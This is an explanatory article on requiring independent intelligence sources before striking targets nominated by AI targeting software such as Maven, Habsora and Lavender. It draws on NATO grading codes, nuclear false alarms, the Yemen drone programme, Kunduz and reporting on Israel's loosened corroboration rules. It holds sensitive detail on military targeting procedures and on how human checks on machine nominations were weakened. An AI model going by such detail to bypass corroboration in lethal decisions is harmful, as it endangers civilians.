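# Requiring independent intelligence sources before striking targets nominated by AI

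## How a machine nomination becomes an approved target

Several armed forces use software that searches intelligence and proposes people or places to attack. A machine nomination is a proposal that no human has yet approved. Because the software makes mistakes, one safeguard is to forbid approval until at least two independent sources support the nomination, both separate from the data the software used. A source is the origin of a piece of information, such as one informant, one intercepted phone, or one satellite pass. How well the safeguard works depends on at what stage of the approval process people consult the sources, and on what the sources confirm.

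Military staffs call this kind of software a decision support system, an idea that is decades old. Older systems followed fixed rules, such as a formula for an aircraft's range, while newer ones learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). One of the newer systems, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and officials credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the US Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Israel's own tools include Habsora for targeting places and Lavender for targeting people.

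### Collection and pooling

In a hypothetical case, an army fighting an armed group in a town intercepts phone traffic there. One phone often exchanges short calls with numbers that analysts already link to the group. Most nights it connects from the same block, and on several evenings other phones linked to the group have connected from there too. Software flags one house on the block as a probable meeting place for the group's commanders.

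All of this began as signals intelligence, which covers intercepted communications and records about them, such as which number called which and when. Intelligence staffs sort what they collect into disciplines by collection method. Imagery comes from satellites, aircraft and drones, human intelligence from informants, and open-source intelligence from public material, including social media. In a statement on its targeting software, last updated in October 2026, Israel's military, the IDF (2024), lists all four disciplines, along with enemy documents and platforms that carry several sensors.

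The safeguard needs independent sources, meaning that, given the truth about the target, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Counting intelligence disciplines is a convenient but sometimes poor substitute for checking this. Two intercepts of the same phone belong to one discipline and may well be one source, because if the phone has changed hands, both mislead in the same way. Two informants also belong to one discipline, but they can be two sources if neither heard the story from the other. A drone that photographs a house and picks up a phone's signal on the same flight uses two disciplines, but a single navigation fault would give the wrong location for both the picture and the phone.

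Before software can compare a phone record with a photograph, someone has to pool them in one system. US Central Command's version of Maven took in 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research centre. These sources are data feeds, and one event can appear in many of them. For the invented house, pooling combines the phone records with a map of buildings, a register of residents and old reports about the town.

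### Flags, scores and errors

Some targeting software recognises objects. In Maven, computer-vision models search satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around potential targets on the user's screen. Other software analyses people's behaviour. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender as combining calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranking people by score. The paper's account rests mainly on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The IDF disputes this account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack.

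A working system usually chains several programs together. Discussing the AI Now Institute's report *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, made the point that each program has its own flaws and feeds the next. If a voice-recognition program attributes a call to the wrong man, the program that maps contacts will record a link that does not exist, and the house's score will rise.

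Say the house gets a confidence score of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can be read as an 87% chance that commanders meet there only if somebody has checked that about 87 in 100 houses with scores around 0.87 really were meeting places. Statisticians call a score that passes this check calibrated. Without the check, the score can only be used to rank houses. This one looks more like the meeting places in the software's training data than a house scored 0.60 does. The check is hard to carry out in a war because an army seldom learns the truth about the houses it left alone, and doesn't always learn it about the ones it hit.

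Someone must also choose the score at which the software nominates a person or place. A lower cut-off produces fewer false negatives (lawful targets that the software misses) but more false positives (nominations that are not lawful targets). Suppose the software scores 1,000 houses, of which 20 are meeting places. With a cut-off of 0.9, it flags 15 houses, 12 of them correctly, which makes 3 false positives and 8 false negatives. With a cut-off of 0.7, it flags 40 houses, 18 of them correctly, which makes 22 false positives and 2 false negatives. An army that is anxious not to miss commanders will prefer the lower cut-off and rely more on the human checks that follow. A two-source rule can remove false positives, but it cannot recover a meeting place that the software never flagged, and it will reject some real ones for lack of a second source.

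### Review, legal advice and the decision

The nomination then goes to an analyst. According to the IDF's account of its own rules, the analyst must independently examine the basis and validity of the software's suggestion and may not rely on the suggestion alone. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Specialists then add legal and other assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF published this account to rebut press reports that its software selected targets by itself, so it is much better evidence of what the rules require than of what busy analysts did.

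The US Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) gives more detail. It was published a year before the Pentagon founded Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System. Its use of "target nomination" can be confusing, because the term refers to a late step in which staffs pick targets for engagement from a list that a commander has already validated. A machine nomination comes before all of that, as a reason to open a file on a possible target.

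Once a staff has proposed the house for development and written up the file, reviewers check that the file is complete. Intelligence agencies then vet it, judging whether it describes the place correctly. The standard participants are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery) and the National Security Agency (signals). Each votes within its own discipline and can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. A specialised agency with no original reporting on the candidate is supposed to abstain, which discourages it from passing off another agency's report as its own finding. For the house, the signals agency could vote based on the phone data, but the imagery agency would have to abstain unless it had pictures relevant to how the house was used.

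In validation, the legal and operational step, a legal adviser makes a recommendation on whether the candidate meets the law of war, and the commander, or a senior officer with delegated authority, accepts or rejects it. Under the manual, the house becomes a target only at this point. It can then go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list with conditions attached. Staffs later draw on these lists, set priorities and seek a further validation, this time for engagement. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the cycle into six phases, with target development in phase 2 and the commander's decision in phase 4.

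Retired American officers put a good deal of weight on the final human decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it. But the legal adviser and the commander mostly work from the file that analysts give them, and if the file is wrong about who uses a house, good legal advice will not correct it. Corroboration has to happen earlier, during the analyst's review or in vetting.

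The 2016 manual allows ten working days for routine vetting and 48 hours for urgent cases, and it suggests about 20 candidates per session. It also lets commanders skip vetting, but advises against it. The campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. Planners may have vetted many Iranian sites years before, so this rate does not show that anyone skipped a step. But nominations that first appear in the middle of such a campaign have to share very few reviewers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army developed Maven, reports that army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

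### Four claims in one nomination

The file on the house combines four claims into what reads like a single assertion that the house is a target. Any one of these claims can be false while the other three are true.

| Claim | In the case of the house | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| This kind of person or object may lawfully be attacked | A house that commanders use for meetings can be a military objective | Law |
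| This one belongs to that kind | Commanders do meet in this house | A witness, an intercepted invitation |
| It is at this location | The meetings are in this building and not the one next door | Imagery, a precise position |
| All this is still true today | The commanders have not moved on | Recent observation |

No amount of intelligence can establish the claim about lawful kinds. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the American manual's own example of an individual target, the chief accountant of a terrorist group. Ten intercepts might prove that a man keeps the group's books and leave it entirely open whether the law permits anyone to kill a bookkeeper. (The manual's definition of a target covers things considered for "possible engagement or other action", so a target in its sense is not always something to bomb.)

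Detecting an object is likewise different from knowing what it is. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the episode from Katrina Manson's book on the project. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Whoever is right about the men, the software had established only that a vehicle was there. A second camera on the same road could have confirmed that without showing who was inside.

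The American manual separates the claims fairly well. Agencies vet a target's function and location as distinct elements, and validation covers whether striking it would be lawful. To keep files current, each command sets a cut-off date for the supporting intelligence. Targets with older files come off the list, and staff should vet and validate them again before putting them back.

Suppose the analyst looks for more evidence about the house. The phone data are weak evidence that commanders meet there, because a man who talks to fighters may be a fighter, a fighter's brother or the shopkeeper who sells them phone credit. A drone photograph shows which building stands at the coordinates but not who visits it. An informant reports serving tea to the commanders in a house on that block. This is strong evidence of how the house is used, but she was last there three weeks ago and cannot pick out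 the building in the photograph. A new intercept places the phone on the block tonight, but it comes from the same phone and so adds no new source. The phone's owner may also be at home while the meetings have moved elsewhere.

An officer who counts sources loosely could treat the drone and the informant as two new sources from two disciplines and approve the nomination. But only the informant supports the claim about what the house is used for, only the drone supports the claim about where it is, and only the original phone supports the claim that the information is still current. A rule that requires two sources without specifying which claim both must support would allow this approval.

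## Where the two-source practice comes from

Armed forces wanted second sources long before software began nominating targets. Naval intelligence officers developed one version of the practice for grading reports, designers of missile warning systems developed another, and the people who run air strikes developed several more. Depending on the version, a second source is one that has a different origin, detects a different physical effect or comes from a different intelligence discipline, and each definition lets different mistakes through.

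### Grading reports

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised a code for grading raw reports, and NATO still uses it. The officer who receives a report gives it a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. The officer is supposed to judge the two separately, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

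| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible (formerly "confirmed by other sources") |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

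The letter reflects a source's record, so F is the right grade for an untested source and doesn't mean the source is unreliable. In the hypothetical case, the informant who served tea to the commanders might rate a B if her earlier reports had mostly proved right. If her story was plausible but nobody else had told it, the story might rate a 3, and the analyst would receive it marked B3.

NATO's 2003 standard reserved 1, the top grade on the number scale, for information that came from a different source than earlier reports on the same subject. If the officer could not guarantee that the source was independent, but those reports made the information likely, the grade was 2. The label for grade 1 has since changed, but confirmation by other independent sources is still the main reason to give it.

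In this system, a second source is any separate origin that reports on the same subject, even one from the same intelligence discipline. A neighbour who had seen the commanders arrive could raise the rating of the tea server's report to 1, provided neither woman had heard the story from the other.

In a 2010s edition of its intelligence doctrine, NATO describes corroboration in much the same way, as comparing intelligence from one source with intelligence from at least one other to find common features or contradictions. NATO recommends this to increase certainty and reduce risk, but acknowledges that most intelligence comes from a single source. It also allows staff to disguise where a report came from to protect an informant, which makes it harder for the next reader to tell whether two reports have the same origin. The intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons made this danger notorious.

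In practice, officers don't assign the letter and the number independently. Researchers found in the 1960s that people mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Later work suggested that they were using the source's reputation to help judge whether the information was true. B2 is reportedly the most common grade today, perhaps because it lets officers endorse a report without sounding overconfident. As a result, the 1 in an A1, which should mean that another source confirmed the report, may mean only that the officer trusts the informant.

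The people who read the codes are inconsistent too. In an experiment published in 1975, US Army captains were given reports about two camps, for example one coded A3 and the other C1, and chose which camp was more likely to be attacked. Separately, they assigned a probability to each code. A captain who picked the camp with the A3 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the code for the chosen camp got an equal or lower probability, and the great majority of captains contradicted themselves at least some of the time.

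In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated codes on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 62% of them said they were familiar with the grading scales. They rated E1 (confirmed information from an unreliable source) above A5 (improbable information from an excellent one) when asked how likely the information was to be accurate, but reversed the order when asked how trustworthy it was.

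The evidence is less clear on what makes an analyst's ratings stable. The 74 analysts in this experiment rated most items twice. Earlier work with smaller groups had found that people rated more consistently when a code's letter and number agreed, as in A1, than when they clashed, as in A5. In this experiment, analysts were most consistent on codes in between, such as A3, and least consistent on codes whose letter and number agreed. The earlier result may have come from the formula used to measure changes in ratings, which penalised answers near the middle of the scale.

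### Two sensors for one missile

The American system for detecting a nuclear attack uses a stricter definition of a second source. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the system worked at the time. Satellites first detected the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and some minutes later ground radars tracked the missile itself. The military called this "dual phenomenology", meaning that the two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects.

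Sensors that detect different physical effects are useful together because they fail in different ways. Other hot things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a launch to an infrared satellite, but radar does not respond to heat. In October 1979 a radar on the American west coast picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch, but the rocket body had no burning motor for a satellite to detect. This physical difference is a reason to believe that the sensors' errors are close to independent in the strict sense.

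A second sensor was more necessary because the first gave so many false alarms. As with the low cut-off for flagging houses, the designers had accepted many false positives to avoid missing a launch. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, and another 78 about detections that might have been a threat to North America.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers called NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command whose computers fed the display, and NORAD had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed missiles coming from land. The Pentagon's command post began to receive warnings that did not match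 those at the Strategic Air Command. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the displays would show two missiles, then none, then 200.

Within minutes every command post had decided that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater write that the posts decided this because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Investigators traced the fault to a single chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's warnings as messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip was randomly turning some of the zeros into 2s.

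A second route for the data helped officers that night, although people sometimes cite this kind of incident as a success for having two types of sensor. Neither type had made a mistake. The satellites and the newest submarine-missile radar sent their readings straight to each command post as well as to NORAD, so officers could compare the processed warning with what the sensors had detected. They had no such check for the other radars, which reported only to NORAD.

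Two sources can be independent with respect to one kind of error but not another. Two displays that draw on the same satellite count as one source on whether a missile is in the air, because an error by the satellite would appear on both, but they count as two sources on whether NORAD's equipment is working. Similarly, an analyst who goes back to the original phone intercepts may catch a mistake by the software that scored the house, but will not find out that the phone has changed hands.

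Before the incident, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had written orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare the direct data with NORAD's. The senators still thought the alert had been prudent, because crews can shut down engines they have started, and many more steps are required before a nuclear attack. A targeting staff could similarly accept one source as enough to send a drone to watch a house, but require more before anyone bombs it.

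Seven months earlier, the radars had helped expose a false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts how a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer in November 1979, and the system sent out a simulated Soviet attack as though it were real. The radar sites detected no missiles. The warning had already reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to telephone the president when he learned it was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

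Targeting staffs can borrow only part of this arrangement. Both sensors detect a missile launch directly, but no sensor can detect that a man is a commander. Although a camera and a phone intercept rely on different physical effects, they usually provide evidence for different claims about him.

### Positive identification and target files

American rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, commonly require "positive identification" before an attack. The card that US commanders issued to ground troops for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined this as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. The standard sets how sure a soldier must be, but not how many sources that takes. A soldier who sees a man fire a rocket can meet it from that observation alone, while a staff officer with five reports may fall short if they all trace back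 to the same phone.

*Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019), a doctoral thesis on intelligence standards in American, British and German targeting, counts positive identification among the "rules other than law". Armed forces write their own rules of this kind and can tighten or loosen them between campaigns.

Aftergood reports that under the Joint Chiefs' 2016 target development standards, which govern vetting and validation, a valid target must perform a function for the enemy that is relevant to the commander's objectives, and attacking it must comply with the law of war. Neither condition requires a minimum number of sources. Vetting adds a second source only if two agencies hold original reporting on the same point. If one does and the others abstain, the vote adds no corroboration.

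The manual applies to the Defense Department and the military services. It does not cover lethal operations by the CIA, which flew armed drones over Yemen in the same years as the military.

### Two forms of intelligence in Yemen and Somalia

A Pentagon study of the military's part in that campaign contains something much closer to a two-source rule. The department's task force on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance circulated it in early 2013. The study examined operations by the Joint Special Operations Command in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. The Intercept, an American news site, obtained two versions and reported on them.

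According to the study, a strike required "near certainty" that the target was present, "based on two forms of intelligence", and "no contradictory intelligence". "Forms" most naturally means intelligence disciplines, so two intercepts would not be enough, but an intercept and a drone video would be. The last condition is useful because it obliges staff to deal with conflicting evidence, while someone looking only for a second source can stop after finding one.

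The requirement applied only to the target's location. Whether the United States should kill him was a separate, earlier decision. Intelligence staff summarised the case against him on what they called a "baseball card", which went up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary to the president. Once the president approved, the task force had 60 days to carry out a strike. To strike, it also needed the agreement of the regional command, the American ambassador and the CIA's station chief, and the host government was supposed to consent too. Any one of them could stop the strike. But these approvals were no substitute for independent sources, because if all the approvers relied on the same card, they could all miss the same error.

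The study called accurate positive identification a "critical" issue because of limited technology and too few surveillance aircraft. The military relied heavily on signals intelligence, much of it from foreign governments, which, The Intercept points out, may have their own agendas. An American analyst who receives an intercept from a foreign service may know little about how the service chose the phone or why it wants the owner killed.

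Heavy reliance on signals can also make the second form of intelligence a weaker check. Suppose a phone's signal leads a drone to a car, and the drone's video shows a man inside. NATO calls this use of one sensor's data to direct another "cross-cueing", and it is an ordinary and sensible way to use a scarce aircraft. Staff now have two forms of intelligence that don't conflict. But the video shows only that somebody is in the car, and the belief that he is the target still comes entirely from the phone. If the target has lent the phone to his cousin, both the signal and the video will lead staff to the cousin.

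Some evidence suggests that identification is the weak point. Mistaken identification accounted for 70% of the cases in which American attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan caused collateral damage, according to the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, quoted in The Intercept. The Pentagon study included no figures for civilian casualties and no examples of bad intelligence that led to a mistaken killing, so readers cannot learn from it how often the two-forms requirement prevented an error, or how often two forms of intelligence pointed to the wrong man.

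The requirement had gaps even as written. The study refers indirectly to "signature strikes", attacks on people whose names nobody knew but whose behaviour looked suspicious. It is hard to see how staff would confirm that a particular target was present when the target had not been identified.

The study's standard for bystanders was a low estimate of harm, while guidelines that the White House released in May 2013 required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Even the stricter standard did not guarantee civilians' safety. In January 2015 a CIA strike in Pakistan killed an American and an Italian whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. The White House said afterwards that, after nearly continuous surveillance, there had been near certainty that the two men were not there.

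### The Kunduz air strike

A commander can have two sources without having two for the same claim, as happened at Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, in September 2009. Taliban fighters had seized two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a river sandbank. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the nearby German base, ordered American jets to bomb the tankers in the middle of the night. He relied on video from the aircraft and on an Afghan informant, but only the informant identified the people around the tankers as insurgents. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians.

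Loosely counted, Klein had two sources from two disciplines, and they agreed. The video was good evidence that tankers were on the sandbank with a crowd around them at that moment, but it could not show whether a small figure in the dark was a fighter or a villager who had come for free fuel. Klein had only the informant's word on who the people were. His staff called the informant back several times during the night, which could reveal a change in the story but did not give Klein a second source on that question.

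There isn't enough evidence to say that the commander broke a two-source rule in this strike. NATO's report on it is classified, as Marchant notes in a chapter on the case, and without that report the strike doesn't show whether alliance rules then required a second independent source. A rule that required only two forms of intelligence might not have helped anyway, since Klein could have pointed to the informant and the video.

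### Written rules and reported customs

The evidence for these practices varies a good deal in quality. The Admiralty grades are in public NATO standards, and a Senate committee published the account of the warning system. The evidence for the two-forms requirement is weaker because it comes from a leaked study that summarised the conditions for a strike. The task force's actual orders might have contained exceptions or definitions that the summary left out.

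Other details come only from people's recollections. Mark McCurley, a former drone pilot who worked on operations in Yemen, told The Intercept that strikes on very important targets went through many lawyers and several levels of review. An unnamed former special operations officer said that analysts had to rebuild the case from scratch when the 60 days ran out, which could create pressure to shoot before the approval expired. Such pressure would not have appeared on a slide, and interviews are often the only way to learn about it. But interviews can seldom establish whether a practice was compulsory. The same caution applies to the two-source requirement reported for Israel's target bank, its store of pre-approved targets.

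Whether a practice is compulsory matters when time is short. An officer who goes ahead with one source when an order requires two has disobeyed it, and an investigator can show this later. But if good units merely expect two sources, the practice can lapse during a busy week without anyone breaking a rule.

Secrecy makes the two hard to tell apart from outside. Marchant found Britain the most secretive of the three countries in her thesis. The United States releases redacted investigation reports, and Germany has had several court cases about its operations abroad. Drawing on incidents like Kunduz, she argues that the standard of intelligence expected before an attack has tightened over two decades but is still not a clear standard that every state can meet. Her thesis does not cover autonomous weapons, but it starts from the hypothesis that nobody will be able to program a system to comply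 with the law of war until states clarify their standards for verifying targets.

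## Israel's two-source rule and the proposals for machine nominations

Israel's military is the best-documented case of an army that required two sources for machine-nominated targets and then loosened the rule in wartime. Most of the detail comes from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who knew the systems, many of them anonymously, and obtained some documents. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so few insiders are likely to confirm the story under their own names.

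### The target bank

Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, had long kept a target bank. It listed exact coordinates for people and infrastructure belonging to Hamas or to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, down to a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building. Three people told the Post that analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. Five people said a senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate each proposed target before it entered the bank.

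Aviv Kohavi, the military's recently retired chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that Habsora generated 100 a day. That would be about a 730-fold increase. But the two figures may not be comparable, because the 50 were ready for the target bank, while the 100 may have included proposals that nobody had checked yet.

Habsora ("the Gospel") runs on hundreds of predictive algorithms. It searches "the pool", the military's single database for all its intelligence, and proposes coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging, which cut a week's work to half an hour. Lavender, developed in 2020, scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and a man's score could rise if his name appeared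 in Hamas's own files. Its scores fed into Habsora along with other programs' estimates.

A former official described the idea as training software to imitate a targeting officer. If the developers trained it on old entries in the target bank, the software would have learned what a confirmed target usually looks like. That would not confirm its new nominations, so an analyst would still have to find two sources for each.

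### From two sources to none

Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, according to two people who spoke to the Post. At the start of the war the requirement fell to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times analysts had to confirm only that the target was male. This person thought it acceptable to halve the corroboration work in wartime, and objected only to the army sometimes skipping it entirely.

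The rule for the target bank required two sources in total, while the rule for Lavender required two pieces of intelligence in addition to its prediction. But two pieces can come from one source, as when the same informant files two reports. "Human-derived" is also ambiguous. It could mean intelligence from informants, or anything a human analyst had produced without the software. The reported rule also does not exclude material that Lavender had already used. If a man's name in a captured Hamas file had raised his score, an analyst might have cited the same file to confirm the prediction.

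Checking that a target is male can catch a few errors, such as when a suspect's phone now belongs to his sister, but it doesn't distinguish a fighter from any other man on the list.

Soldiers also used facial recognition to find people whom Lavender had flagged. They obtained live photographs of people in their homes and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that these people were still active members. A match was good evidence that a particular man was at home, but not that he belonged in the database, because the software would have matched his face even if he had been added by mistake.

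The most serious allegation, that strikes went ahead with no corroboration, has the least support and rests mainly on one soldier's account. Three people described the two-source rule for the target bank, and two described the cut from two pieces of intelligence to one. The allegation that officers checked only a target's sex is better supported. It came from the Post's source and, earlier, from +972 Magazine, the Israeli-Palestinian news site that revealed Lavender in April 2024. +972 reported that officers often confirmed nothing else before authorising a bombing, according to the summary by Longreads (2024). The Post gives no number of cases for either practice.

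### Review times and the 10% error figure

Vetting a recommendation from Habsora or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, according to the Post. UPI (2024) reported that an officer told The Guardian it took 20 seconds per target, and that a human added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Both accounts could be right, because the 20 seconds refers to men whom Lavender had marked, while the longer range also covers Habsora's nominations.

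Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people, and about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock. If all 300 had spent 12 hours a day only vetting these names, they would have needed about 51 days at five hours a name, or half a day at three minutes a name. Five hours may be enough to read the information the army already has on a man, but finding an informant who knows him can take weeks. A commander could not have kept the original rule and still had thousands of human targets in the first weeks of the war.

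In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott, a war crimes researcher, made a similar estimate for military lawyers. Israel's air force said it had bombed 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten lawyers were on duty at any time, which works out at about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that a lawyer need not review every file, especially in a large war. Elliott acknowledged that the military had probably validated some of the targets in advance, such as known rocket sites. Those may have had two sources for years, so the pace of bombing is weak evidence about how carefully anyone checked the new nominations.

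The best-known figure for Lavender's accuracy also comes from +972's report. According to Longreads's summary, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists while knowing that the system made what the army regarded as "errors" in about 10% of cases. A source quoted in ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official Targeted* (2024) was more precise, saying that 10% of the people slated for killing did not belong to Hamas's military wing.

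On that reading, the 10% is the share of nominations that were wrong about membership. It doesn't include mistakes about where a man lived, and it isn't the chance that Lavender would flag any given civilian, which would be far lower because most civilians never appeared on the list. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of those people would not have been in the military wing. The true number could well be higher. Elliott repeats a claim by the newspapers' sources that Unit 8200 loosened Lavender's search criteria in the first weeks of the war, and looser criteria usually raise the share of wrong nominations.

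The Israeli military called +972's figures "baseless in fact", according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion. Many later accounts draw on the same +972 report, so they add no support for the figures. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), for example, cites +972 for its description of Lavender. The Post did its own reporting, but some of its anonymous sources may also have spoken to +972.

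### The Israeli military's account

The IDF's public statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, describes a standing procedure that forbids all intelligence officers from relying solely on Habsora and Lavender to identify a target, however accurate the systems are. An analyst must re-examine the sources behind a suggestion from Habsora and also consider additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant".

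The statement gives no minimum number of sources. It neither confirms nor denies that the target bank had a two-source rule or that anyone cut the requirement for Lavender.

Most of the Post's account could therefore be true even if the IDF's is entirely accurate. After the requirement dropped from two pieces of intelligence to one, analysts still needed something besides Lavender's prediction, so the prediction was not the sole basis. The accounts conflict only over the strikes with no corroboration, and perhaps over those where analysts checked only the target's sex. Even in those cases, the IDF is describing regulations now in force, while the soldier was describing what people did early in the war. Elliott took much the same view in 2024, writing that Israeli officials were explaining what the tools were for, while the newspapers' sources were explaining how people used them.

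### How "not the sole basis" differs from two sources

In the hypothetical case of the house, the software gave a score of 0.87 based on one phone's records. Suppose the analyst opens those records, confirms the calls and their dates, and agrees that commanders probably meet there. A trained person now supports the nomination as well as the software, but both relied on the same phone. If that phone belongs to the shopkeeper who sells the fighters credit, the software and the analyst are both wrong.

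An analyst who rereads the records can find the software's mistakes, but only a second source, such as the informant who served tea, can show that accurate records are misleading. An army needs both checks, because under a two-source rule alone, a hurried clerk could tick two boxes without reading either report.

Officials sometimes describe the first check in words that suggest the second. In April 2024, an IDF spokesman told The Guardian that the IDF's directives require analysts to conduct "independent analysis", UPI reported. This means that analysts must form their own view, which they can do even when their only evidence is a single bad intercept.

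The word "sole" also rules out very little, because almost any extra fact, even that the target is a man, would mean that the software was not the only basis. The IDF's wording leaves the analyst to decide whether other sources are relevant, and an analyst who already trusts the software's suggestion has the least reason to look for them. Breaches would also be hard to prove, because an investigator can count the sources in a file but would struggle to show that the suggestion alone persuaded someone.

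There is a reasonable case for the looser wording, because a fixed number of sources takes no account of their quality. Two vague rumours from different villages would be enough to permit an attack, while an attack on men whom a drone operator can see loading a rocket launcher would have to wait for a second source, and the rocket could kill people during the delay.

### Proposals from outside governments

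The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, comes fairly close to asking for corroboration. An annex to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated April 2025, contains 16 preliminary recommendations on decision support systems. Under the thirteenth, software cannot be the sole basis for a legal assessment, and users need to cross-check its outputs against "all other reasonably available intelligence".

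This is broader than a two-source rule, because an analyst who has found two supporting reports must still read the third, which may contradict them. But it sets no minimum number of sources. If staff hold only the phone records on the house, an analyst can study them, find nothing else to check and still approve the nomination. Another recommendation encourages armed forces to slow down deliberately at certain points, which might help by giving staff time to collect more intelligence.

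In August 2024, Zhou, a Red Cross legal adviser, and Greipl, a Geneva researcher, had made the more specific proposal that software should let users cross-check its outputs "against data from another source". They presented this as one way to help people question those outputs. Designers would have to build the feature, and an analyst could leave it unused. The proposal also includes no test for whether the other source is independent.

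Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false output from a decision support system does harm only if a human believes it and acts on it. They conclude that safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. They also recommend that states consider separate international talks on these systems and fund more research. Their proposal relies on human review, but a reviewer who has only the system's own data will often have no basis for challenging its output.

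Human Rights Watch has joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, in calling for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had ensured, among other things, that humans deliberate over each use of force and that people can explain and trace what the systems do. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), the British campaigning group Article 36 calls on states to halt software-driven target recommendations until international rules exist. It wants those rules to require traceability and to prevent such software from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions.

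A ban on using software as the primary basis for targeting is stricter than a ban on using it as the sole basis. A high score plus one vague report from an informant would be enough under a "sole basis" ban, but probably not under a "primary basis" ban. There is no agreed way to weigh a score against a report, though, so two honest officers could disagree about which was primary.

Neither organisation asks for a particular number of sources, which would fit awkwardly with a call to stop because it would set terms on which the practice could continue. But any two-source rule depends on the traceability they want, because without a record of where two reports came from, no one can tell whether they share an origin. Human Rights Watch also answers the argument that wartime justified the cut from two pieces of intelligence to one. It says an army that chooses a method of fighting that leaves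 too little time to verify targets should not be able to use the lack of time as an excuse.

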